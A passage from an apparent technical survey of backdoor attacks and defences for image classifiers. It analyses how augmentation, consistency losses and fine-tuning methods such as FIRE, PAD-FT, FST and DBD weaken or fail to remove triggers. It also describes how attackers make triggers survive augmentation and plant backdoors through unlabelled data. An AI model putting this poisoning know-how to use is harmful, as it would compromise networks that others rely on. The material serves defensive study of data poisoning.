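Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, also look for triggered images, but they use changes that affect those images less than clean ones. They multiply every pixel value, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), by a number $n$ and cap the results at 1. On CIFAR-10 they tested a corner patch and a faint pattern that differs from image to image, with enough poisoning for an attack success rate of at least 99%. As $n$ grew, the backdoored network's confidence in its original prediction fell for clean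 images and stayed fairly stable for poisoned ones. In a network without a backdoor, confidence fell for both, so the stability comes from the learned backdoor rather than the trigger's appearance.

Guo and colleagues turn this into a score, the scaled prediction consistency:

$$SPC(x) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{n \in S} \mathbb{1}\{C(n \cdot x) = C(x)\}$$

Here $C(x)$ is the predicted class and $S$ is a set of multipliers such as {3, 5, 7, 9, 11}. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the prediction stays the same and 0 otherwise. If the network still classifies a clean cat as a cat at a multiplier of 3 but at none of the others, the score is 0.2. If it classifies a triggered cat as an aeroplane at all five, the score is 1, and SCALE-UP flags the image. Clean images from some classes also score high, so Guo and colleagues adjust the score for each class when they have a few clean examples.

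Simple arithmetic explains most of this for a black-and-white patch. Black pixels stay at 0 whatever the multiplier, and white pixels are already at the cap, so amplification leaves the patch unchanged. A multiplier of 3 turns every other pixel above one third white, and a multiplier of 11 does the same to anything above 0.09, so the cat disappears. The arithmetic doesn't explain the result for the faint pattern, which amplification does change.

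Guo and colleagues also give a theoretical result, but it is weaker evidence than the experiments. They model the network as a kernel regression, which is simpler, and prove that a scaled triggered image keeps the target label as the number of poisoned images approaches the number of clean ones. Real attacks poison far fewer images, but Guo and colleagues argue that a network that overfits to the poisoned images behaves the same way.

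In *FLARE*, Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) found a limit to this finding. They changed either the pixels or the weights and measured how far the network's confidence in its original prediction fell. With a BadNets patch and a single target class for all poisoned images, the drop differed clearly between poisoned and clean images. The drop was about the same for both in all-to-all attacks, where the attacker relabels each poisoned image as the next class in the list, and in untargeted attacks, which use random labels.

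Hou and colleagues conclude that networks have difficulty overfitting to these triggers. A simpler explanation may apply to all-to-all attacks, where the network must still recognise a cat to output the class after "cat", and amplification makes the cat unrecognisable. With a single target class, the network can output that class without recognising the object, so the backdoor can survive.

The results on rotation and amplification are therefore compatible, because rotation moves the trigger away from the pixels where the network learned it, while amplification leaves it in place and often just as visible. The same reasoning applies to flips, which move the trigger, and to brightness and contrast changes, which don't. The numbers don't carry over directly, though, because ordinary augmentation is far gentler than a multiplier of 3. In Li and colleagues' tests, the strongest brightness setting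 lowered ResNet-34's clean accuracy only from 94.1% to 93.4%. Predictions on images with the patch hardly changed either, so brightness changes of that strength don't distinguish a trigger from an object.

### Overlays, stripes and warps

Li and colleagues' main tests used small patches. For other triggers, we can partly work out from the formulas which augmentations disturb them. Changing brightness typically multiplies every pixel value by a factor $b$. Changing contrast typically replaces each pixel value $x$ with $cx + (1-c)m$, where $c$ is the contrast factor and $m$ is the image's average grey level.

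Brightening a blended image, with $k$ as the overlay, gives

$$b\,(\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x) = \alpha(bk) + (1-\alpha)(bx)$$

so the overlay and the object become brighter together, and one is as visible relative to the other as before. The exception is where pixels reach pure white, because the overlay disappears there. Changing the contrast also scales both parts by the same factor. A flip mirrors the overlay. Random noise then becomes a different pattern, while a nearly symmetric picture hardly changes.

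Li and colleagues used a universal adversarial perturbation as the trigger. This kind of noise-like pattern usually covers the whole image. Flipping the test images cut the trigger's success rate from 100% to 0.7% on ResNet-34 and to 3.6% on VGG-19.

Stripes are a harder case for the flip. The SIG trigger adds $\Delta\sin(2\pi jf/m)$ to column $j$, where $m$ is now the image width and $f$ the number of waves. After a flip, column $j$ holds what used to be in column $m+1-j$. Since $f$ is a whole number,

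$$\Delta\sin\left(\frac{2\pi(m+1-j)f}{m}\right) = -\Delta\sin\left(\frac{2\pi(j-1)f}{m}\right)$$

A flip keeps the stripes' width and direction but swaps light and dark and shifts the pattern by one pixel. On a 32-pixel image with six waves, this is the same as moving the stripes sideways by less than two pixels. A network that detects vertical stripes of this width anywhere in the image would respond just as strongly after the flip, but one that depends on their exact positions might not. Chen and colleagues' success against SIG doesn't show whether flipping weakens the response, because rotation, unlike a flip, tilts the stripes. Changing the brightness only changes the stripes' strength. With $\Delta = 20$ and factors between 0.6 and 1.4, the strength varies from 12 to 28, and the object's contrast changes in proportion.

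Brightness has even less effect on a warp. WaNet moves pixels along a fixed field and blends neighbouring values, so brightening a warped image gives the same result as warping a brightened one, except where pixels reach pure white. Contrast changes also leave the displacements unchanged. A flip does change the warp, because it mirrors the field and a random field doesn't match its mirror image. WaNet's training teaches the network to ignore other warps, so the mirrored warp should fail to trigger the backdoor, though this is a prediction from the design and not a measurement.

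Shrinking does disturb WaNet's warp. In *Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026), shrinking and padding WaNet's triggered CIFAR-10 images raised the share that the network assigned to their true class from 3.90% to 65.63%. For a Blended attack, the share rose only from 0.18% to 33.82% on CIFAR-10 and from 0.27% to 4.14% on a dataset of German traffic signs. Li and colleagues' result, in which a four-pixel shrink almost completely defeated a faint square, is therefore a poor guide to Blended attacks in general.

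### Networks that have trained on flipped images

In practice, the network has often been trained on the mirrored trigger, which the reasoning about flips so far assumes it has not. This happens because an attacker who plants files in a dataset does so before the training code applies its usual random flips. If the code flips each image with a probability of one half, over 100 passes through the data each poisoned image appears about 50 times with its patch in the bottom left corner, still labelled "aeroplane", so the network can learn to associate the patch with that label in either corner.

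For their main networks, Li and colleagues cropped the training images at random before stamping the square, so the square always covered the same pixels. They list no flips among their training augmentations, so the drop from 100% to 0.8% was measured on networks that had never trained on a mirrored square.

Li and colleagues also tested what they present as a stronger attack, in which they applied random flips and shrinking to the poisoned images after adding the trigger. They applied the same changes to the clean images so that the changes themselves couldn't become a trigger. On both networks, the attack success rate for the corner patch was 100% on test images that were unchanged, flipped or shrunk by four pixels. For the faint square it was never below 98.7%. A victim who augments poisoned data in the ordinary way would produce much the same training data.

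A consistency loss based on flips has nothing to correct if the backdoored network already assigns both the triggered image and its flipped copy to the target class. How much flips can help therefore depends on how the original network was trained, which a defender who downloaded it may not know. Training with random crops could similarly make a backdoor survive small shifts. That might partly explain why shrinking recovered the true class for only 67.43% of the images with a BadNets patch in Ahlers and colleagues' tests, though their network and training settings also differed from Li and colleagues'.

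An augmentation can still disturb a trigger if it goes beyond the range used in training. When Li and colleagues trained on images shrunk by up to four pixels and then shrank the test images by more than four, the attack success rate dropped sharply. A defender would therefore do better to use changes that the original training is unlikely to have included, such as an unusual rotation, as long as the network still recognises the objects.

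### Triggers made to survive augmentation

Attackers can also design triggers to withstand augmentation. Turner and colleagues worried that flips and crops would hide a corner patch during training and weaken their label-consistent attack, so they put the pattern in all four corners, mirrored to match. A flip then leaves the trigger unchanged, and a crop that cuts off the right and bottom edges still leaves the pattern in the top left corner. In Li and colleagues' tests, this symmetry protected the trigger against flips but not against a four-pixel shrink.

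Poisoning with transformed triggers is more general, but it seems to need more poisoned images. Li and colleagues' label-consistent attack poisons only a quarter of one class. On VGG-19 with unchanged test images, its success rate fell from 95.6% to 86.0% when the trigger varied during training. When the test images were shrunk by four pixels, the attack succeeded 90.9% of the time with the varied trigger, compared with 3.7% with the fixed one.

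Training with transformed triggers also helps an attack work on photographs of printed images. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) printed triggered CIFAR-10 images and photographed them from different distances. The fixed corner patch failed on the photographs, while the version trained with transformed triggers worked on all of them. The test used only a handful of pictures, but it gives attackers a reason to build such triggers even if defenders never flip images.

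### Using augmentation to find the trigger's direction

Ahlers and colleagues use augmentation to repair predictions while the network is running. Their method, FIRE, leaves the weights alone and works on images that some other detector has already flagged as triggered. It makes a copy of each flagged image with jittered colours and a slight blur, and averages the difference in features over $N$ flagged images:

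$$\hat{b} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big( h(\tilde{x}_i) - h(\gamma(\tilde{x}_i)) \big)$$

Here $h$ gives the features at a chosen layer, not necessarily the last. If the augmentation weakens the trigger but leaves the object mostly intact, $\hat{b}$ points roughly in the direction the trigger shifts the features. FIRE combines this estimate with a second one, the difference between the average features of flagged and clean images, and subtracts the result from the features of each new flagged image.

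By the tenth flagged image, the share of triggered CIFAR-10 images assigned to their true class had risen from 5.27% to 86.22% for BadNets, from 0.18% to 64.00% for Blended and from 3.90% to 71.44% for WaNet. A version using only the augmented copies also worked, but less well. Ahlers and colleagues warn that such estimates may be weaker if the network has trained with the same augmentations.

This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that colour changes hardly weaken a backdoor. The blur may cause much of the effect, since it smears a small patch. Features can also move some way in the trigger's direction without changing the predicted class. FIRE can use these small movements because it compares features directly. A consistency loss on outputs, like PAD-FT's, can use them only if they change the class probabilities, which may barely change if the network already gives "aeroplane"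 a probability of 99%.

FIRE's results also depend heavily on the layer where the trigger's direction is subtracted. In a separate test with known triggers, Ahlers and colleagues computed this direction from 100 pairs of images with and without the trigger. For Blended, subtracting it after the first layer recovered the true class for 92.97% of triggered images, compared with 50.55% after the last block of layers. For WaNet, the best layer gave 89.69% and the last block 59.96%. One attack, which generates a separate trigger for each image, was easiest to undo at the last block, but for most of the others the late features had already lost some of the information that identifies the object. PAD-FT's repair has to use features from these late layers.

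## What the loss can change when the fine-tuning images are clean

Flipping an image can disable a corner patch. If the model labels a cat image with the patch "aeroplane" but labels its flipped copy "cat", the consistency loss is large. This penalty can arise only if the fine-tuning set contains images with the patch. If every image is clean, the loss compares predictions on clean images with predictions on their flipped or brightened copies. It can then weaken the backdoor only indirectly, by changing weights that also affect predictions on triggered images.

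### The gradient when only the last layer trains

PAD-FT trains only the classification layer, which makes the effect of the loss fairly easy to work out. The features $\phi(x)$ stay fixed, and the score of class $k$ is $w_k^T\phi(x)$, leaving out biases. A small change in $w_k$ changes this score in proportion to $\phi(x)$, so each image contributes its feature vector, multiplied by some number, to the gradient for $w_k$. If $W$ is the matrix with one row of weights per class, the gradient of the whole loss has the form

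$$\nabla_W \mathcal{L} = \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}_c} \Big( u(x)\,\phi(x)^T + v(x)\,\phi(\gamma(x))^T \Big)$$

The vector $u(x)$ gives the rate at which the loss changes with each class's score on the original image, and $v(x)$ gives the same rates for the augmented copy. Each term is an outer product, a matrix made by multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other. Replacing cross-entropy with a squared distance, or adding a stop-gradient, changes $u$ and $v$ but not the feature vectors.

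Suppose the trigger shifts an image's features in a direction $d$ that is orthogonal to all these vectors, so $\phi(x)^Td = 0$ and $\phi(\gamma(x))^Td = 0$ for every fine-tuning image. Multiplying the gradient by $d$ then gives zero, so gradient descent never changes $Wd$, and the trigger adds the same amounts to the class scores after the repair as before. This is a deduction from the formula, not an experimental result, but it applies to any loss that depends only on the outputs for clean images and their augmented copies.

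Weight decay is an exception, because it shrinks all weights at every step. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.0005, both common values, $Wd$ shrinks by about 1% over 2,000 steps. With a learning rate of 0.5 and the same weight decay, it shrinks by 39%. The weights for cats and aeroplanes shrink too, but the supervised loss increases them again. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient of each weight separately, can also change $Wd$ if $d$ mixes several features.

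In practice, clean images rarely lack the trigger's direction entirely. ResNet-18 has 512 features before its last layer, and 2,500 images will probably cover every direction in that space unless some features are zero on all of them. How strongly the trigger's direction appears in clean images matters more, because the gradient is weak when the direction appears only weakly.

### Outweighing the trigger

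Suppose a network has three features that measure how strongly an image shows a cat, an aeroplane and the trigger. The cat class has weights (1, 0, 0) and the aeroplane class has weights (0, 1, 4). A clean cat image with features (2, 0, 0) scores 2 for "cat" and 0 for "aeroplane". With the trigger added, its features are (2, 0, 1), so it scores 2 for "cat" and 4 for "aeroplane", and the network classifies it as an aeroplane.

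The network gives the clean cat a probability of only 88% for "cat", so the supervised loss still pushes the cat weight up. If fine-tuning raises it from 1 to 2.5, the triggered cat scores 5 against 4 and the attack fails on this image. (Real training would split the change between the two classes, raising the cat class's weight on the cat feature and lowering the aeroplane class's weight on it, with the same effect on the difference.)

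But the trigger still adds 4 to the aeroplane score, so fine-tuning has outweighed the backdoor without erasing it. A less obvious cat with features (1.5, 0, 1) scores 3.75 for cat and 4 for aeroplane. A stronger trigger on the original cat, (2, 0, 1.5), gives 5 for cat and 6 for aeroplane. The model still classifies both as aeroplanes. Before fine-tuning, the attack worked whenever the cat feature was less than 4 times the trigger feature, and now it works when the ratio is below 1.6. The attack success rate falls whether the trigger is outweighed or erased, so a lower rate doesn't show which has happened.

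If the trigger feature is zero on all fine-tuning images, training also can't take the shortcut described earlier, which was to raise confidence by doubling all the last layer's weights and leave the backdoor as it was. Gradient descent can only increase the weights for features that clean images have. The part of PAD-FT's cross-entropy that rewards confidence could therefore help to outweigh the trigger, although the supervised loss does this too.

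Fine-tuning on clean images is slow to outweigh the trigger when the network is already confident. Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives clean cats 99% for "cat" and triggered cats 99% for "aeroplane". On a clean cat, the score for "cat" leads by $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$, so the trigger must shift the difference between the scores by about 9.2. To outweigh that shift, fine-tuning has to double the lead on clean cats, which raises the probability of "cat" from 99% to 99.99%. With ordinary cross-entropy, the size of the gradient on each score is one minus the probability of the correct class, so it shrinks from 0.01 to 0.0001 as the lead grows.

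Augmented copies can speed this up. If the network gives a brightened cat image only a 90% probability of being a cat, the consistency loss pushes that image's scores by 0.09, nine times as hard as the supervised loss pushes the original's scores. As before, training on the brightened image with its label would push about as hard (0.10).

Outweighing the trigger also assumes that the cat feature stays active when the attacker adds the trigger. Liu and colleagues suggest that a backdoor could instead work by suppressing neurons that clean images activate. If suppression left the triggered cat with features (0.2, 0, 1), the cat weight would have to exceed 20.

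### When a clean image resembles the trigger slightly

Suppose that raising the contrast makes the corner of a clean cat picture look a little like the patch, so that the augmented copy has features (2, 0, 0.2). With the original weights it scores 2 against 0.8. The probability of "aeroplane" is 23.1%, compared with 11.9% for the unchanged picture. With a stop-gradient on the original output, the consistency loss gives the aeroplane weights the gradient

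$$(0.231 - 0.119) \times (2,\, 0,\, 0.2) \approx (0.225,\, 0,\, 0.022)$$

The trigger weight now receives a gradient and starts to shrink. But the aeroplane class's weight on the cat feature falls ten times as fast, because the copy shows ten times as much cat as trigger. After a small step, about 95% of the improvement on a fully triggered cat comes from the cat feature and the rest from the trigger weight.

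The choice of loss affects this balance. The table gives the gradient for two of the aeroplane class's weights, leaving out the separate supervised loss on the original picture:

| Loss involving the augmented copy | Weight on the cat feature | Weight on the trigger feature |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy with the label "cat" | 0.463 | 0.046 |
| Consistency, cross-entropy, stop-gradient | 0.225 | 0.022 |
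| Consistency, cross-entropy, no stop-gradient | 0.477 | 0.022 |
| Consistency, Kullback–Leibler divergence, no stop-gradient | 0.057 | 0.022 |
| Consistency, squared distance between scores, no stop-gradient | 0 | 0.320 |

In this example, plain training with the label pushes the trigger weight down twice as hard as PAD-FT's loss does. The squared distance is on a different scale, so only the ratio within its row is comparable. The gradient of the squared distance points along $\phi(\gamma(x)) - \phi(x)$, the change that the augmentation made, which here is (0, 0, 0.2), so it acts only on the trigger weight. Consistency regularisation would erase a trigger most directly in this case, but that requires a loss that PAD-FT doesn't use and an augmentation that makes clean images more like triggered ones.

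It isn't obvious that flipping an image or changing its brightness imitates a backdoor trigger. A flipped picture of a cat is still an ordinary picture of a cat. Raising the contrast might imitate a black-and-white patch, but it seems unlikely to imitate a particular warp or a faint overlay of Hello Kitty.

### How strongly clean images activate the backdoor

*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey with its own experiments, points out that in one earlier study most filters reacted at least slightly to the trigger, rather than splitting into one group for clean images and another for the backdoor. So some of the trigger's effect probably passes through filters that clean images also activate, and fine-tuning can change how the network uses those filters.

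*UNIT* (2024) compared 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned images and found that the neurons most responsible for a backdoor had far larger activations on the poisoned ones. *BAN* (2024) attributes the failure of ordinary fine-tuning to the fact that clean data does not activate the backdoor.

Liu and colleagues' experiments allow a rough test. They fine-tuned both their networks with dormant backdoor neurons and those in which clean and backdoor behaviour shared neurons, which should give fine-tuning more to work with. These are the attack success rates:

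| Task | Dormant neurons, before → after | Shared neurons, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% → 0% | 99.8% → 0% |
| Speech | 77.0% → 43.5% | 78.0% → 52.0% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% → 92.1% | 89.9% → 41.9% |

The traffic-sign result fits the gradient argument well, and the speech result counts slightly against it. The face result is harder to explain, because fine-tuning removed the backdoor without lowering clean accuracy, even though it supposedly could not update the backdoor's neurons. Liu and colleagues don't explain this. Fine-tuning may have outweighed the trigger's effect, or it may have changed earlier layers that feed the dormant neurons. Either way, the argument about the last layer does not show that ordinary fine-tuning must fail.

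Some defenders supply the missing activation artificially. *BAN* adds noise to the neurons, chosen to raise the loss and so activate the backdoor, and trains the network to give the correct label despite the noise. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) estimates the shift that the trigger causes in the features, adds it to the features of clean images and trains on the sum with the correct label. In the three-feature example, the shift is (0, 0, 1). Adding it to the features of a clean cat image gives the aeroplane class's trigger weight a gradient of 0.88, about 39 times the gradient from the high-contrast picture under PAD-FT's loss. This method depends on a good estimate of the shift.

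### Training every layer

If fine-tuning also updates the feature extractor, it can change the features of a cat image containing the trigger patch, even though the fine-tuning set has no such images. The same filters process clean and triggered images, so changing a filter to suit clean cat images also changes its response to the patch.

This doesn't guarantee a useful change. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) analyses a two-layer linear model, $v^TBx$, in which both the feature matrix $B$ and the last layer $v$ train. The gradient for $B$ is again an outer product, this time with the input images. If a direction $u$ in pixel space is orthogonal to every training image, $Bu$, the features' response to that direction, never changes, even though all the layers train. The paper is about why fine-tuned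 networks do badly on unfamiliar data, but the same algebra applies to backdoors.

In their linear model, only the flip could add much beyond the original images. A brightened image is a multiple of the original, so it adds no new direction except where pixels reach pure white. A contrast change adds at most the direction of a uniform grey image.

The result does not carry over directly to real networks, which are not linear. Clean pictures also have pixels in the bottom right corner, so the patch is not orthogonal to them as the proof requires. Still, Kumar and colleagues found in experiments with deep networks that fine-tuning changed the features of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones. A picture of a cat with a black-and-white square in the corner is at least somewhat unfamiliar to a network being fine-tuned on clean pictures of cats.

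The low starting loss is a more practical obstacle because it leaves only small gradients in every layer. The survey cites measurements in which ordinary fine-tuning barely changed the size of the weights.

### Entangled features

The three-feature example gives the trigger its own feature. That roughly matches the separate cluster that Min and colleagues saw at 10% poisoning, but not the mixed features they saw at 1%, which they call entangled. In the example, an entangled triggered cat might have features (0.2, 1.9, 0), almost the same as a real aeroplane at (0, 2, 0). There is then no trigger weight to shrink, and the cat weight would have to exceed 9.5 to classify this cat correctly.

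This distinction helps explain why tuning only the last layer worked at high poisoning rates, which the clusters alone did not explain. Larger clean weights can outweigh a trigger that has its own direction. Min and colleagues also used learning rates of 0.3 to 0.7 for the last layer, high enough that any weight decay would noticeably shrink the trigger's weights. Both explanations are guesses, since nobody measured the weights along the trigger's direction.

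At low rates, where tuning the old last layer failed, Min and colleagues also replaced that layer with a new, random one and then trained the whole network. This reduced the average attack success rate only to 52.60%. A random restart discards whatever weight the old layer put on the trigger, so it should have removed most of the backdoor if the trigger had a separate feature. Wang, Hong and colleagues also failed to remove backdoors by retraining the last layer from scratch, which again suggests that the trigger had no separate feature.

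### Feature Shift Tuning

Min and colleagues' remedy, Feature Shift Tuning (FST), makes the features move by forbidding the last layer to return to its old weights. It starts with a random last layer $w$ and the old feature extractor, whose weights are $\theta$, and trains both to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(w, \theta) + \alpha \langle w, w^{ori} \rangle \quad \text{with} \quad \|w\|_2 = \|w^{ori}\|_2$$

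$\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary supervised loss on clean images and $w^{ori}$ is the old last layer. The inner product $\langle w, w^{ori} \rangle$ multiplies matching weights and adds up the results. Because $w$ is kept at the same length as $w^{ori}$, the inner product depends only on the angle between them. It is largest when they are identical and smallest when they point in opposite directions. Without the fixed length, training could keep lowering the penalty by making $w$ larger.

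The penalty's gradient is $\alpha w^{ori}$, which does not depend on the fine-tuning images. For the aeroplane class in the three-feature example, with $\alpha = 0.2$, it is (0, 0.2, 0.8). At each step, the penalty therefore lowers the trigger weight four times as much as the aeroplane weight. Clean aeroplane images raise the aeroplane weight again, but no clean image raises the trigger weight.

When features are entangled, the penalty has to work by changing the feature extractor. If the aeroplane weights point away from their old direction, the network can recognise aeroplanes only if the extractor moves their features to match. The loss doesn't require the features of cat images with the trigger to move too. They might move anyway, because these images pass through the same filters, but in Min and colleagues' plots they ended up clearly apart from the features of real target-class images.

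The table compares the repairs on CIFAR-10, averaged over the same eight combinations of attack and poisoning rate:

| Repair | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.68% | 89.94% |
| Train the old last layer only | 94.35% | 90.91% |
| Train all layers | 92.61% | 74.36% |
| New last layer, train all layers | 93.64% | 52.60% |
| New last layer, frozen; train the extractor | 91.81% | 15.11% |
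| FST | 93.30% | 0.36% |

Each repair used 1,000 clean images, and FST needed only 10 passes through them. Over a wider set of 19 combinations, including WaNet and SIG, it reduced the average attack success rate from 87.81% to 0.52%. For one of the 19, an attack designed to entangle the features, the rate fell from 83.03% to 1.37%. When Min and colleagues varied $\alpha$ for BadNets and Blended, the rate fell below 5% as $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 0.1, which is good evidence that the penalty causes much of the reduction.

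Results on German traffic signs suggest that the direction of the change matters as well as its size. Training the extractor against a frozen random layer left an average attack success rate of 43.87% on these images, while FST left 0.41%.

FST lowered clean accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, from 85.22% to 79.67%. Min and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.2$ for CIFAR-10 but 0.001 for Tiny-ImageNet with a larger network, which supports the survey's criticism that the penalty doesn't adjust for the size of the last layer. On VGG-19, which ends in several linear layers, penalising only the last one failed, so they had to penalise all of them. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) reports that FST reduced the success rates of other attacks to single digits, but that the paper's new attack still succeeded 31% to 100% of the time. A low success rate after FST doesn't prove that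 the backdoor is gone. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) found traces of the backdoor in networks that FST had repaired.

PAD-FT could add FST's penalty to its last layer, but its frozen feature extractor would leave entangled features entangled.

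## When poisoned images remain in the fine-tuning set

A defender who selects fine-tuning images from a poisoned training set, as in PAD-FT, may select some poisoned ones. If augmentation disables the trigger in one of these, the consistency loss pulls together the model's conflicting outputs for the original and augmented images. This can weaken the backdoor if the original's output moves towards the augmented image's, or strengthen it if the reverse happens.

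### Which output moves

Suppose the fine-tuning set contains a cat with the corner patch and the attacker's label "aeroplane". The network assigns this image probabilities of 0.98 for "aeroplane" and 0.02 for "cat". Flipping the image puts the patch in the wrong corner, so the flipped copy gets 0.85 for "cat" and 0.15 for "aeroplane".

If the original output is the target, cross-entropy raises the flipped copy's aeroplane score with a strength of 0.98 − 0.15 = 0.83, and the network learns to classify the flipped picture as an aeroplane too. If the augmented output is the target, cross-entropy lowers the original's aeroplane score with the same strength, and the network learns to classify the triggered cat as a cat. PAD-FT's formula uses the original output as the target.

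The three-feature network from the previous section gives almost exactly these probabilities if the triggered cat has features (2, 0, 1.5) and its flipped copy has (2, 0, 0.07). The numbers measure cat, aeroplane and trigger. The table shows how the consistency loss alone changes the aeroplane class's weights in one gradient step of size 1:

| Target | Weight on the cat feature | Weight on the trigger feature |
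|---|---|---|
| Original output, stop-gradient | +1.66 | +0.06 |
| Augmented output, stop-gradient | −1.66 | −1.25 |
| Original output, no stop-gradient | +1.60 | +0.01 |

When the target is the network's output on the original image, the network mostly learns to classify cats as aeroplanes. Clean cat images in the fine-tuning set correct this, but they don't stop the trigger weight from slowly increasing. If fine-tuning updates every layer, the network can also learn the mirrored patch as a second trigger.

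When the augmented output is the target, the trigger weight falls by 1.25, more than fifty times as much as it did with the high-contrast clean cat in the previous section. A poisoned image with the right target is therefore very useful for the repair.

Without a stop-gradient, both outputs move, but PAD-FT's cross-entropy pushes the original's scores by only 0.03, against 0.83 for the flipped copy, because a probability of 98% barely responds to small changes in the scores. The two outputs therefore meet close to the attacker's class. Even the squared distance between scores, which moves both sides equally, leaves the attacker's class ahead in this example. "Aeroplane" leads by 4.0 on the original and "cat" leads by 1.7 on the copy, so the halfway point is a lead of about 1.1 for "aeroplane", or a probability of 76%.

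### When the attacker's label stays

PAD-FT also applies the supervised loss to this image, with the label "aeroplane". This loss keeps the model's output for the original image at the attacker's class, and the consistency loss trains the model to give the flipped copy the same class. Training on the flipped copy with the attacker's label would push its aeroplane score by 0.85, almost the same as 0.83.

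Reversing the target would help, but perhaps not enough. If $p$ is the original's probability of "aeroplane", ordinary cross-entropy pushes the aeroplane score up by $1-p$ and the consistency loss pushes it down by $p - 0.15$. With weights $\beta$ and $1-\beta$, the two balance at

$$p = \beta + 0.15\,(1-\beta)$$

For $\beta = 0.5$ this is 0.575, so the network still classifies the cat as an aeroplane. With the symmetric cross-entropy and $A = -4$, the balance is at 0.71. Using ordinary cross-entropy, the defender would need a $\beta$ below about 0.41 to get this image back to "cat". (The calculation holds the target fixed and looks at one image alone. In real training, other images change the same weights.)

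She could also discard the label. But neither discarding labels nor reversing the target helps if the attacker put the trigger on a real aeroplane. The label is then correct, and the model predicts "aeroplane" for both copies whether or not the flip disables the trigger, so there is no disagreement to use.

### Planting a backdoor through unlabelled images

Attackers can plant a backdoor through semi-supervised learning, where the network itself labels most of the training images. *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr, 2022) assumes an attacker who can add images only to the unlabelled data. The attacker puts a faint pattern across unlabelled images of the target class. If that class is "horse", the network first learns to recognise horses from the clean labelled images, so it labels the patterned horses "horse" too. It then trains on them with that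 label and learns the pattern, which is easier to recognise than a horse. In the paper's experiments with FixMatch, the patterned images acquired the target label before the attack success rate rose.

The tests covered 18 combinations of dataset and learning method, with five methods that use consistency and the network's own labels. Poisoned images made up 0.2% of the training data in nearly every case, or 100 images on CIFAR-10. The attack success rate was above 80% in 14 combinations and between 49.8% and 57.1% in the other four. On CIFAR-10, it ranged from 81.5% to 96.8%. Clean accuracy was little help in detecting the attack, and with FixMatch on CIFAR-10 it was higher with the attack (93.5%) than without it (91.1%).

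Poisoning more images did not always help the attacker. When more images were poisoned, some received labels other than the target class, so the labels linked the pattern to the target class less consistently. Attacks that put a fixed trigger on images of other classes failed for the same reason.

Connor and Emanuele studied the same problem using FixMatch with 250 labelled CIFAR-10 images, poisoning 1% of the training set. When they moderately distorted the triggered images to make the objects harder to recognise, the average attack success rate was 93.6% with FixMatch and 82.58% with supervised training. Without distortion, the rates were 73.7% and 32.9%, respectively. Very strong distortion made the attack fail against FixMatch, because the network assigned the triggered images to many different classes and learned to ignore the trigger.

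In the reported runs, the attack success rate stayed low for a long time and then rose sharply. Once the network began to associate the trigger with the target class, it assigned that class to more triggered images, and training on those labels strengthened the association. Soon nearly all the triggered images had the target label, including some that the network had confidently assigned to another class.

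These networks were trained from scratch. A network that already has a backdoor starts fine-tuning past the tipping point, because it confidently assigns triggered images to the target class. If its own predictions on those images serve as training targets, fine-tuning will tend to preserve the backdoor.

Softer targets might slow this down, but they are not much of a defence. FixMatch uses hard labels, while a similar method called UDA keeps the probabilities. In a preliminary test by Connor and Emanuele with one target class, the attack success rate was 99.62% with FixMatch and 59.45% with UDA. But Shejwalkar and colleagues reached an 81.5% success rate against UDA on CIFAR-10 with only 0.1% poisoning.

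### How much strong augmentation helps

The methods in these studies use much stronger augmentation than flips and brightness changes. It can cover part of the image or combine several random distortions. Shejwalkar and colleagues measured its effect in ordinary supervised training on CIFAR-10, without any consistency loss:

| Trigger | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate, no strong augmentation | With strong augmentation |
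|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 5% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| Pattern across the whole image | 0.2% | 99.8% | 88.9% |

Clean accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points. Connor and Emanuele found a similar contrast with FixMatch, where a 4×4 patch in one corner gave an attack success rate of 1.37% and an 8×8 patch gave 94.50%. Strong augmentation can therefore stop a network from learning a small trigger, but the network often still learns larger ones. Both results are about preventing a backdoor, which is probably easier than removing one the network has already learned.

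### Relearning the features without labels

Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, propose a defence that uses consistency training but first tries to make the targets trustworthy. The defender trains a new network on the poisoned dataset in three stages. (The method is known as DBD, for decoupling-based backdoor defence.)

1. She removes all the labels and trains the feature extractor with a contrastive loss on strongly augmented copies of each image.
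2. She freezes the extractor and trains the last layers on all the images with their given labels, using symmetric cross-entropy.
3. She keeps the labels of the images with the lowest loss, discards the other labels, and fine-tunes the whole network with a semi-supervised method.

Without labels, nothing pushes the extractor to group a cat carrying the patch with aeroplanes. In Huang and colleagues' plots for two patch attacks, triggered images lay close to other images of their true class. The label "aeroplane" then looks like an ordinary labelling mistake and produces a high loss, so the third stage discards the label. If the network predicts "cat" for this image, training it to make the same prediction on augmented copies no longer strengthens the backdoor.

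Chen and colleagues ran a baseline close to the first two stages, training the extractor without labels and then training a classifier on all the poisoned labels. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 2.60% for BadNets but at least 99% for stripes and two blended overlays. Augmentations that break up a patch evidently left enough of the overlays and stripes for the extractor to learn them. The baseline's average clean accuracy was only 84.65%, which is a good reason for a third stage.

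### Why the results for DBD disagree

Several teams have run DBD as a comparison for their own defences. *Training with More Confidence* (2022) reports attack success rates below 2% for all six attacks tested on CIFAR-10, including 1.25% for BadNets. Two later defences, which also discard suspect labels, come from *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* and from Zhu, Wang and colleagues, in *The Victim and The Beneficiary*. Their DBD results for BadNets on CIFAR-10 are similar, but those of Xu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues are not:

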